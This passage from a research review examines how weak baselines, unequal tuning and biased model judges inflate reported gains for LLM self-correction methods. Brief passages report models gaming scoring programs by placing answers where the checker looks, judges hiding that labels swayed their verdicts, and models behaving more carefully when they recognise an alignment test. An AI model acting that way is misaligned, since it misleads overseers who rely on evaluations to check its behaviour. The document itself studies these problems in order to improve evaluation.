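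Kamoi and colleagues turned these points into a checklist. A study of whether models can correct themselves should withhold the correct answers from the correction process, use a strong prompt for the first draft, and give that draft the same tools and training as the revision as far as possible. A study that claims its method beats others should compare them using similar amounts of computation. A separate checklist for negative results requires strong prompts for the revision. Huang and colleagues' rerun of the word task arguably fails that requirement.

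### Tuning one side and choosing the tests

Tuning one method more than another can make it appear better when the two are equally good. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts for a new method and one for the baseline on a 100-question test, then reports the best score for each. If every prompt would score 70% in the long run, each score would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method would score about 78.6% and the baseline about 70%. In practice the gap would be smaller, because prompts tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones right and wrong. The researcher could remove the gap by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

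*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) describes unequal tuning in research on neural networks for tables of data, where the main rivals are models built from decision trees. Tree models are quick to train and therefore quick to tune. Yet a 2024 study that proposed a neural method searched a narrower range of settings for its tree-based rivals than an earlier benchmark had, and left out several of the strongest rivals. It also used 12 data sets, compared with the benchmark's 45. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon had already retested some neural networks of this kind in 2022, using the data sets from the papers that introduced them, and found that the tree models performed better.

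The choice of tests is harder for readers to check because they can't see the results that were left out. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that researchers typically choose which rivals to include, rescore those rivals themselves, and choose which benchmarks to report. The studies that Ebiele and colleagues examined used between 2 and 19 data sets, and some reported results for only part of the data they had described. Researchers can have good reasons for leaving out a data set, but they are more likely to look for such reasons when their new method has done badly on it.

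### Counts from machine learning

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, counted unfair comparisons in research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, and 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some papers ran the standard method at a much higher accuracy than their own method reached, which made the standard method slower than it needed to be for a fair comparison. Others picked an inefficient standard method. Three papers compared their method with a weaker baseline in the abstract and with a stronger one in the results or appendix.

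McGreivy and Hakim then reran comparisons from ten of the papers against stronger baselines, and the standard method won in seven. They had concentrated on highly cited papers and simpler problems, so the proportion may differ in the rest, but in the papers they reran, the weak baselines had often changed the winner. The weak baselines may reflect a lack of expertise rather than loyalty, since a machine-learning researcher may not know how to choose a good solver for a particular equation. The resulting error still favours the method that the researcher knows better.

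Stoltz and colleagues report that Chandak and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in work closer to AI feedback. Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning had improved the reasoning of language models. The papers gave the models much lower scores before training than other researchers had already reported, and this accounted for the apparent gains. Stoltz and colleagues suggest that such discrepancies can come from the wording of prompts, limits on length, or a scoring program that fails to recognise correct answers. Scoring failures are a particular danger in studies of training, because a model that learns to put its final answer where the program searches for it will score higher without reasoning any better.

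In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) audited variants of SMOTE, a 2002 technique that helps a program learn to recognise a rare category by generating artificial examples of it. In papers proposing a variant, the new method beat the original in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Independent studies found smaller gains when researchers used a strong learning algorithm and tuned the threshold at which it assigns a case to the rare category. This suggests that part of the variants' advantage came from testing them in weak set-ups, where there was more room to improve.

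Ebiele and colleagues examined a sample of 28 studies, published between 1994 and 2025, that introduced new methods of feature selection (choosing which columns of a data set a model should use). For each study, they calculated the share of data sets on which the new method beat every rival. The average was 78.0%, and it fell from 100% in studies from the 1990s and 2000s to 68.5% in those from the 2020s.

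The decline may reflect an increase in rivals rather than fairer comparisons, since the average number of rivals rose from 2.6 to 7.7 over the same period. If all methods were equally good, the recent studies, with an average of 1.4 new methods each, would have a win rate of roughly 15%, so 68.5% is still far above chance. Part of the excess arises because, when a study reported several set-ups, Ebiele and colleagues used the one in which the new method won most often.

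High win rates can also arise even when every experiment is fair. Suppose many research groups each have a new method that is exactly as good as the old one. Each group tests its method on ten data sets and publishes only if it wins on at least seven. About 17% of the groups would publish, and the published methods would have an average win rate of 74%. New methods may also win because they are better. Researchers design them to fix known faults in older ones, and we would expect two decades of work to have improved on SMOTE, which dates from 2002. This explanation is the machine-learning version of the true efficacy hypothesis, and a count of wins can't rule it out.

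### Independent tests of self-correction

An independent test avoids some of these problems because the people running it did not invent the method. Two recent benchmarks of self-correction seem to give conflicting results.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Another model, GPT-4.1, marked each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. The models had five turns to improve their answers without being told what was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 31%, gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

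When Lee and colleagues told the models which criteria they had failed, the scores rose sharply, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% by the fifth turn. This resembles the loops that consult an answer key, because the feedback and the marks come from the same checklist. The result shows that the models can usually fix a fault once someone identifies it. Kamoi and colleagues had reached the same view from earlier studies, and concluded that the difficulty was in producing reliable feedback.

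The result has exceptions. Some models made noticeable progress on the law problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved by about 13 percentage points on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, which is about four more correct answers.

Sean Welleck co-wrote both RefineBench and Self-Refine, so RefineBench is not fully independent of the methods it tests. Loyalty to Self-Refine would have favoured a better result, which makes the poor result more persuasive. But the team also had an interest in a poor result, because a new benchmark is more useful if current models do badly on it.

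Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, were more optimistic. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, compares 11 correction methods on existing tests of reasoning and programming. Self-Refine raised the average score of nine models on all six tests where the researchers tried it. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the average rose from 18.56% to 40.69%.

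The scores before revision are suspiciously low. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Six of the nine models scored less than that, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.53%, which on 100 questions is about four standard deviations below guessing. Ignorance alone can't explain such a low score. Either the models did not receive the options, or there was a problem with how they gave their answers or how the researchers scored them.

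The prompts may explain this. In the templates Tie and colleagues published, the baseline prompt adds only an instruction to put the final answer in a box at the end. The Self-Refine template gives the model nine worked examples before its first draft and another four to guide its feedback. These are arithmetic problems, so they would not teach the model any science, but they could show it what a complete answer looks like. If the whole gain came from revision making the answers readable to the scorer, the scorer would have had to miss just over half of the baseline answers.

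A more cautious adjustment raises every score below 25% to 25%, both before and after revision. The average then rises from 26.8% to 41.2%, a gain of 14.4 points instead of 22.1. This may still overstate the gain, because a model whose answers went unrecognised could have been doing much better than guessing.

The study's other methods give mixed evidence. RCI, whose prompts are much closer to the baseline's, gained only 1.4 points on GPQA. Chain-of-Verification also starts with a bare prompt, yet it gained 18.9, so the worked examples can't be the only explanation. On grade-school maths, telling the model to think step by step in a single call raised the average by 5.5 points, slightly more than the 5.3 from Self-Refine. On the harder MATH test, Self-Refine scored about 9 points above the step-by-step prompt, which is better evidence for the loop than the GPQA result.

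Independent researchers can also run a method badly. In one example from Tie and colleagues' paper, the task is to find the degree of a polynomial, but the Self-Refine loop reviews a program that counts cars in a car park. The program passes the review, and the final answer about the polynomial is wrong. The method's inventors would probably have noticed the mismatch, as an experienced supervisor would notice a therapist using the wrong manual. So if the gain is smaller in an independent test, the inventors may have exaggerated, or the testers may have run the method badly.

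RefineBench is better evidence than CorrectBench on whether models can improve their answers unaided. Its models start from the full question and receive no new information before revising, so a gain is less likely to come from a prompt that explains the task better the second time. Its weakness is that it relies on a model as the judge. CorrectBench covers more methods, but its GPQA result should carry little weight until someone explains how the models scored below chance.

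### Scoring allegiance in AI papers

None of these reviews and benchmarks scored how committed the researchers were to the methods they tested. This evidence therefore can't show whether commitment predicts results in AI, as it does in psychotherapy, where the average correlation is 0.262. Researchers could test this by adapting reprint analysis.

The coders would start with papers that compare the same two methods, such as Self-Refine and a single call, on the same benchmark with the same model. For each method they would record whether an author had invented it, had argued for it in earlier papers, or worked for a company that sold it. They would score unequal prompts and tuning separately from loyalty, whereas Maddox and Berle combined loyalty and uneven trial design in one scale. Like Dragioti's coders, they would not see the results, so their copies of the papers would omit the abstract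 and results sections.

The main comparison would be between results for the same method reported by its inventors, by researchers who had proposed a rival, and by researchers with no stake in either. Suppose Self-Refine gained 8 points in its inventors' papers, 3 in neutral papers and 1 in rivals' papers. A real advantage for the method could not by itself explain those differences, because the method is the same in all three groups. The coders could then check whether the differences shrank among papers with equally good first prompts, which would suggest that commitment had affected the results partly through the quality of those prompts. The sample should also include sceptics, such as researchers who have already published a paper arguing that self-correction fails.

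If the correlation were as large as in psychotherapy, about 112 independent comparisons would give the study an 80% chance of detecting it. The study would need more papers if many came from the same laboratories or reused the same prompts. Published papers would also leave out experiments that researchers abandoned, so the study would ideally include tests whose organisers had committed in advance to publishing the results.

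## Judges who know, or can guess, which answer was revised

Even with equal prompts and equal tuning, a comparison can be biased if whoever scores the answers can tell which ones the new method produced. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from medical trials in which two people assessed each patient and only one of them knew which treatment the patient had received.

### Two ways of measuring rater bias

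Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. The outcomes were yes-or-no and mostly subjective, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the researchers divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio for treatment failure by the blinded assessors' odds ratio. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors saw a larger benefit. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so knowing the treatment exaggerated the benefit, lowering the odds ratio by about a third.

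Misjudging a few patients was enough to produce this difference. In the typical trial, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on 3% would have removed the difference in the treatment's effect. Suppose each arm has 100 patients, and blinded assessors count 25 failures with the treatment and 35 without it. The odds ratio is 0.62. If unblinded assessors count six of those 25 failures as successes, which is 3% of all the patients, the odds ratio drops to 0.44 and the treatment looks 30% better on this measure. High agreement between two judges is therefore poor evidence that neither is biased.

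Unblinded assessors were more lenient than blinded assessors towards both groups. They recorded 18% fewer failures in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups, and this extra leniency towards treatment was the main source of distortion in the comparison. Hróbjartsson and others repeated the analysis in 2013 for outcomes measured on a scale, such as the severity of symptoms. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors added 0.23 standard deviations to the treatment's effect. That is more than the difference between many established psychotherapies.

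*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. To the researchers' surprise, the unblinded trials showed no larger benefit on average. Across 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes, containing 397 trials, the ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. Hróbjartsson was the senior author of this study too, so rival loyalties are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

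The two designs can give different results because separate trials differ in more than blinding. A trial without blinded assessors may also have enrolled a broad range of patients under ordinary clinical conditions and done little to keep them on the treatment. Such trials tend to find smaller benefits, which could cancel out the inflation from unblinded raters. Some supposedly blinded assessors will also have worked out who had which treatment, which makes the two groups of trials more alike than their descriptions suggest. MetaBLIND could use only meta-analyses that included both kinds of trial, and reviewers may be more willing to pool the two when their results agree.

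Comparing two assessors of the same patients avoids all this, but few trials have both, and those that do may be unusual. A team might pay for a second assessor because it suspects that the outcome is easy to bias. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because an average ratio between 0.86 and 0.96, an exaggeration of 4% to 14%, would fit inside both intervals. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, rated the evidence from within trials as moderately certain and the evidence from between trials as less certain. It seems safe to conclude that knowing the treatment can change a rating, but not that every unblinded study exaggerates by a third.

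It is less clear whether a rater's own hopes cause the bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of how much they might want the treatment to succeed. The score did not predict the size of the bias (p = 0.60), but with 21 trials the analysis could have detected only a strong relationship.

Psychotherapy trials are also hard to blind because patients often rate their own outcomes, and they know whether they have had therapy. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that 44 of 52 trials reported blinded assessors, but 26 relied on questionnaires that patients filled in themselves. A model that grades its own revision is in much the same position, because it may know which answer was revised.

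AI researchers can easily copy the stronger of the two medical designs by showing a judge the same text with and without a label and checking whether the score changes.

### Telling the judge about the revision

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in CALM, a set of tests for 12 biases in model judges. To test for "refinement-aware bias", they had six models each answer 500 questions of general knowledge and opinion, then polish their own answers. Each model scored its polished answers twice, once alone and once with the conversation that had led to them. The error rate is the percentage change in the average score, regardless of direction.

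| Judge | Polished answer alone | With its history | Change | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 | 5.80% |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 | 3.33% |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 | 1.15% |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 | 1.33% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 | 1.66% |
| Claude-3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 | 2.17% |

The error rate doesn't show whether seeing an answer's history raised or lowered a judge's score. Four judges scored the answer higher when they could see its history and two scored it lower, and the six changes average almost exactly zero. These results show no sign that models in general give extra credit for revision. But a study that relied on Claude-3.5 might still slightly overstate the benefit of revising, and one that relied on GPT-4o might understate it.

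A judge also learns more from the history than from a label, because the history includes the first draft. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o polished an answer about where a man who has to dig a well might be living, mainly by adding a sentence about self-sufficiency. A judge who sees both versions can reasonably give less credit for such a small improvement, or more credit if the draft was poor, without necessarily being biased.

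*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested judges without showing them the draft. Eight judge models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt contained either no background, a note that the text was a revision, or that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text, but the judges were not told this.

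Seven of the eight judges gave the same texts lower scores when they were shown the earlier score. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and the share of texts that passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Scores from two of the Llama models barely changed. The revision note alone generally had a smaller effect. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no background, 4.80 with the note and 4.36 with the low earlier score. For that text, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9.

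This bias would work against a critique-and-revise method. If a program passes its log to the judge, the log shows that a revised answer is a second attempt after a failure, while an answer from a single call has no such history. However, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only failing scores, and a log showing steady improvement might bias the judge in favor of the revised answer.

The effect appeared in classification as well as in marks out of five. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify 219 marketing messages that a company's compliance system had already classified correctly, as confirmed by people. Its accuracy was 76.3% without any background and 68.5% when the prompt contained a wrong earlier label.

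Labels saying who wrote a text, or when, can also change a verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six judge models to choose between the answers in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. They added an invented label after each answer, then swapped the labels and asked again. On the factual questions, judges tended to favour an answer labelled as an expert's over one labelled as an ordinary person's. On both kinds of text, they ranked human authors above AI and AI above an unknown source. These source labels moved the factual verdicts of GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and Qwen3-235B by only 6 or 7 points, but dates had much larger effects. Dating one answer 2025 and the other 1950 moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points on factual questions, and Claude-3-Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing.

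A judge has some reason to distrust a scientific explanation from 1950, so part of the 30 points may be sensible. The 71 points are harder to defend, since a story doesn't go out of date in the same way. "Revised" is a different label from either of these, although it does suggest a newer version. Researchers could measure its effect directly with the same design, by swapping the labels "first draft" and "revision" in half of the comparisons.

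The judges rarely mentioned the labels in their written reasons. For source labels the rate never went above about 2%, and for dates it was zero or close to it in most cases. Two models often mentioned the dates on factual questions, but their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points. So researchers cannot tell from a judge's explanation whether a label affected its verdict.

Removing labels, earlier scores and revision histories before judging is more reliable than telling the judge to ignore them. When Kapetanovic and colleagues added such a warning on one summarising task, GPT-4.1 took off 0.46 points for the low earlier score, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking it to reason step by step increased the penalty to 0.63. On the compliance messages, by contrast, the warning reduced the estimated loss of accuracy from 7.8 points to zero. A researcher would therefore have to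 test the warning on each new judge and task. Deleting a line from the prompt is easy and always removes that line's influence, but it doesn't remove clues in the answer itself.

### Clues in the text

A revised answer may be longer than the draft, have more headings, or open with an apology for a mistake that the reader never saw. It may include the phrase "to clarify" when nobody has asked for clarification. A judge can recognise a revision from some of these features. Others, such as length, can bias the result even if the judge doesn't know which answer was revised, because the judge favours long answers and the method produces them.

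Ye and colleagues tested the effect of length by having GPT-4-Turbo expand the worse of two answers to a mathematics or science question while keeping its content much the same. Judges that had already compared the original answers kept their verdict in 88% to 98% of cases after the change. When they repeated a comparison with nothing changed, they kept it in at least 97%. Padding therefore reduced each judge's consistency by between 2 and 11 percentage points.

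These pairs differed clearly in quality, while a draft and its revision are often much closer. Ye and colleagues found that judges were generally easier to sway on a second set of questions, where the answers were closer in quality, and suggested that the small gap left more room for bias. When the researchers made answers longer still, some judges began to mark them down.

Tone can have a larger effect than length. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite the better answer in a sad voice, and GPT-4o kept its original verdict only 34% of the time. Not all of this is bias, since a sad explanation of a maths problem is arguably a worse one. Adding a line of apology is also a milder change than rewriting the whole answer. But the result suggests that a loop that leaves apologies in its revisions could lose votes even when it has corrected the mistakes.

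Newer judges do better on some of these tests. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three judge models chose between a correct answer and a wrong answer that had some superficial advantage.

| Advantage given to the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
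| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

The percentages show how often the judge chose the correct answer. Gemma did little better than chance on the pairs with invented citations. The citations may not have caused all of these errors, because a judge that doesn't know the answer will sometimes choose wrongly anyway, and Yin and colleagues did not report how the judges did on the same pairs before adding the citations. The high scores on the length and formatting tests may not carry over to other kinds of writing. Those tests used school mathematics, where a good judge can work out the answer and ignore the presentation. Presentation may count for more in a letter or an essay, where there is nothing so definite to check.

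A preference for revised answers is a bias only if the revisions are no better than the drafts. In the building manager's notice from earlier, the first revision is longer because it names the building and gives the hours, so a judge is right to prefer it. The later suggestion to fill a jug is more debatable. A score of 9 out of 10 for the first revision doesn't show whether the judge valued the hours or just thought the notice looked thorough. To find out, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for instance by padding the draft to the length of the revision without adding the hours. If the judge then likes the draft just as much as the revision, the judge was responding to length.

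Adjusting statistically for length can remove part of a method's real benefit along with the bias. The adjustment estimates how much judges reward each extra word and subtracts that amount from longer answers, even when some of the extra words carry the missing information. Giving both arms the same word limit is usually fairer, because each method can still use its words differently. But a word limit also changes the task, and a method that works by adding detail may do badly under a limit that its users would never impose.

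Order also matters, but is easier to deal with. If the researcher always lists the draft first and the revision second, a judge who tends to choose the second answer will seem to favour revision. When Ye and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, ChatGPT gave the same verdict 57% of the time and Claude-3.5 83% of the time. The three newer judges that Yin and colleagues tested did so between 80% and 87% of the time.

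The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders, so that a judge who always picks the second answer gives each side half the votes. The result still depends on how inconsistent verdicts are treated. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the judge prefers the revision in both orders for 40, the draft in both orders for 20, and a different answer in each order for the other 40. Splitting those 40 equally gives the revision a win rate of 60%. Discarding them gives it 67%, or 40 of the remaining 60. Either figure is valid, but a paper should state which one it reports. Swapping the order also doesn't correct for length or tone, which are the same in either position.

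Warning the judge about these features gave mixed results. Yin and colleagues told each of three judges which bias to watch for. The warning about citations raised accuracy by 12 points for two judges and 24 for the third. Warnings did little good against formatting and length biases, the ones that revision is most likely to trigger. The formatting warning slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges, and the length warning helped only Claude Opus 4.6.

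A second pass, which applies critique and revision to the judge itself, worked better. After the judge had given its verdict, Yin and colleagues asked it to analyse the verdict for a named bias and then reconsider. This improved the score in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. In a smaller comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, the average score across seven biases rose from 91.2% to 94.4% when the request named the bias, and to 93.0% when it mentioned only "any systematic bias". More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on naming the right bias. Yin and colleagues did not test asking the judge to look again without mentioning bias, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra pass alone.

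### Judges that share a model with the method

A model that runs a loop like Self-Refine may overrate the result if it also scores it, as an examiner may overrate an essay that makes the points they would have made. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the proof writer overrated its own proofs.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied this problem inside the self-refinement loop. They measured self-bias by comparing a model's scores for its own output with a separate measure of quality. All six models they tested scored their own output too highly, on tasks including translation and mathematics. Revision made the text more fluent, but it also widened the gap between the model's scores and the text's actual quality. Larger models showed less bias, and accurate outside feedback reduced it. A model's own scores are therefore a poor way to judge whether its loop is working or when it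 should stop.

Ye and colleagues found signs of self-preference even when judges did not know who had written an answer. Five of six models scored their own answers higher than other models did. The gap was largest for Qwen2, which gave its own answers an average of 7.64, while the other models gave them 6.58. ChatGPT scored its own answers lower than the others did, at 5.21 against 5.72.

That comparison cannot separate a judge who favours itself from one who is generous to everybody. As with the unblinded assessors, general leniency matters much less than extra leniency towards one side. To measure the extra part, researchers also need scores for a rival's answers:

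*self-preference = (own score − rival's score, from this judge) − (own score − rival's score, from other judges)*

Suppose a judge gives its own answers 7.6 and a rival's 7.4, and other judges give the same two sets 6.6 and 6.5. The judge scored its own answers 1.0 higher than the others did, but it also scored the rival's 0.9 higher, so its self-preference is only 0.1. If it had given the rival 6.5, its self-preference would be 1.0. This calculation assumes that the other judges don't favour either set.

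A model's judgment of a piece of work may depend less on being told that the work is its own than on whether it resembles what the model would have written. Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review a verdict, describing it either as the model's own or as another model's, and final accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points. The verdict was the same in both cases, so the result shows only that the claim of authorship made little difference, and the study tested reviews of verdicts, not of answers.

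Researchers can avoid the most direct conflict of interest by using a judge from another company, but the judge and the writer may still be connected through their training data. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and others of "preference leakage", in which a judge favours models trained on data that it, or a closely related model, generated. Companies do not always disclose where their training data came from, so a researcher may not know that two models are related. Unrelated judges can also share biases. If three judges from three companies all favour headings and long answers, a majority vote among them will be more stable but no less biased. Training on a biased judge's scores increases the bias, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

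Human judges share no weights with the model, and a study can hide the condition from them by removing labels and randomising the order. But they are slow and expensive, and they have their own biases. Bai and colleagues' raters rewarded evasive answers until the instructions changed. Thorough-looking prose may also impress people who don't know the subject well, and a rater who reads hundreds of answers may learn to recognise the style of a revision. A sensible compromise is to have blinded people score a random sample of the pairs and check whether the model judge gives the method a bigger advantage than they do. Measuring how often the two agree is not enough, as the 78% agreement in the medical trials showed. Where a program can check the answer, as in the test with 20 to 30 required words, it is better to use the program than a human or model judge.

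### Asking judges to guess

After removing the labels and tidying up the text, a researcher can test whether the blinding worked by asking the judges which answer in each pair was the revision. Judges who can't tell should be right about half the time. With 100 pairs, a score from about 40% to 60% is consistent with guessing.

A higher score at guessing which answer was revised is harder to interpret, because correct guesses may reflect a real difference in quality. If the revision really is better, a judge that assumes the better answer is the revised one will often be right, even if it detects no difference in style. Clinical trials have the same difficulty, since patients who recover may guess that they had the real drug.

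Questions with known answers can help show whether judges identify revisions by correctness or by style. Suppose a study has 200 pairs of answers. In 50 pairs only the revision is correct, in 30 only the draft is correct, and in the other 120 both are correct or both are wrong. A judge who goes by correctness alone will identify the revision in all of the 50, none of the 30 and half of the 120. That makes 110 out of 200, or 55%, without using style at all. A judge who recognises the style of revisions will do well in every group. The 30 pairs in which revision spoiled a correct answer are therefore the most useful. If judges identify the revision in most of them, they are using something other than correctness.

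Asking judges to guess the revised answer before they score would draw their attention to what the study is trying to hide. If a model is asked straight after scoring, in the same conversation, it may give a guess that merely fits its verdict. A separate call that contains only the two answers avoids both problems, though it shows what the model could have worked out, not what it used when scoring. Guesses well above chance mean that the study has lost its protection against bias, but they don't show that bias occurred, because a judge can recognise a revision and still score it fairly. A judge who fails to spot the revision may still favour it for being longer.

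Even with a blinded judge, the model under test may behave differently because it is being tested, just as therapy patients may try to be good patients because they know they are being treated. A model can sometimes recognise that a prompt comes from an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, and it may then behave more carefully than it would with an ordinary user. A critique can make this more likely, because an instruction to look for anything harmful in the last reply is a strong hint that the test measures harmlessness. A model that answers in a single call never gets that hint. The revised reply may therefore be more cautious even if the critique found nothing wrong, and a perfectly blinded judge would correctly score it as less harmful.

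## What the same computation buys without critique

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, but the method is usually compared with a single call. Fair prompts and a blinded judge don't correct this imbalance. The simplest other way to use seven calls is self-consistency, which has the model work through the question seven separate times and returns the most common answer. The model never sees its earlier attempts or critiques any answer. If self-consistency scores as high as Self-Refine, then Self-Refine's lead over a single answer is not evidence that critique helped.

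### Text without content

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. A model that writes out its working therefore does more computation than one that answers immediately, and it can read back its intermediate results. A critique may contain a useful remark, but it also gives the model a few hundred more tokens of computation before it answers again.

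Researchers can separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of a critique's content by using filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler carries no information about the question, so any improvement must come from something other than its content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that in early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Newer models do benefit. In the post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on competition maths problems that it had to answer with no written working. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked steps.

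*Reading Between the Dots* gives evidence that two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do part of their computation at the filler positions. Copying a model's stored internal state at those positions from one question to another swapped the answers. This suggests that the filler does more than change how these models interpret the task, which any change to a prompt can do.

But the benefit depends on the kind of filler, and it levels off and eventually reverses as the filler gets longer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler on the model Qwen3-235B. In one test of four-digit multiplication, where the model scored 90.6% without filler, Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, but lists of animals or colours cut accuracy to almost zero.

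A sham critique may therefore help a recent model by giving it extra computation, or distract it badly. But these experiments stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, which a critique-and-revise loop normally allows, so the extra computation probably helps less in such a loop.

### Why a vote helps, and where it stops

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. A vote of seven is right when at least four attempts are right:

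*P* = 0.290 + 0.261 + 0.131 + 0.028 = 0.710

The four terms are the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven correct answers. Voting raises accuracy from 60% to 71% without any critique. With 21 attempts, accuracy would reach about 83%, and with 101, about 98%.

By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote of seven is right 29% of the time, and more attempts reduce that further. A benchmark usually mixes both kinds of question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half. Its average for a single attempt is still 60%, but a vote of seven scores 99.7% on the first half and 12.6% on the second, which lowers the average to 56%.

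Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because wrong answers tend to scatter. The right answer can win with 30% of the votes if no wrong answer gets more than 20%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition maths problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers, and more than half of the problems that voting got right were ones the model answered correctly less than half the time. At least one of the 256 answers was correct for 88% of the problems, so for 43% of the problems the model produced the correct answer but it lost the vote.

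Correlated errors are the usual explanation for such a ceiling. If *n* attempts have an average correlation of *ρ*, then for the purpose of estimating accuracy they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Across the whole set of problems, Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.40, which would make any number of attempts worth at most 2.5. But almost all of it arose because attempts at the same problem share its difficulty. For any one problem, separate batches of answers had nearly the same success rate, and the remaining correlation was 0.0007. The vote stalled because of wrong favourites, which would defeat it even if every attempt were independent. Using different models doesn't necessarily help either. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, so the nine were worth about two.

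Voting also needs many samples when the top two answers are almost equally likely. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-Time Scaling Paradigms*, proved that if the right answer leads its nearest rival by a probability gap of Δ, voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples to find it. Best-of-*n*, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one that a scorer prefers, needs only about 1/Δ. For a lead of 55% to 45%, that is roughly ten samples instead of a hundred. This reduction depends on a scorer that can recognise the right answer, and more sampling doesn't supply one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point formally and lists ways to get one: running the code, checking the proof, or using a trained reviewer with relevant information.

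In Bay and Yearick's data, a critic that always recognised a correct answer would have nearly doubled the score. Whether critique beats voting depends largely on whether a model can identify its own correct answers more reliably than picking the most common answer would.

### The first tests at equal cost

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared self-consistency with more elaborate methods under a limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency could draw 20 answers. Debate had six copies of a model argue for three rounds, which took 18 calls. Reflexion, in which a model judges its own answer and writes a reflection before trying again, could make ten attempts with nine reflections between them. On five sets of maths, common-sense and factual questions, self-consistency beat or matched both, and Reflexion generally came last. Debate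 matched self-consistency for the first six calls, when it is just a vote among six answers. Once the copies began reading one another's answers, debate gained less and the answers became less varied.

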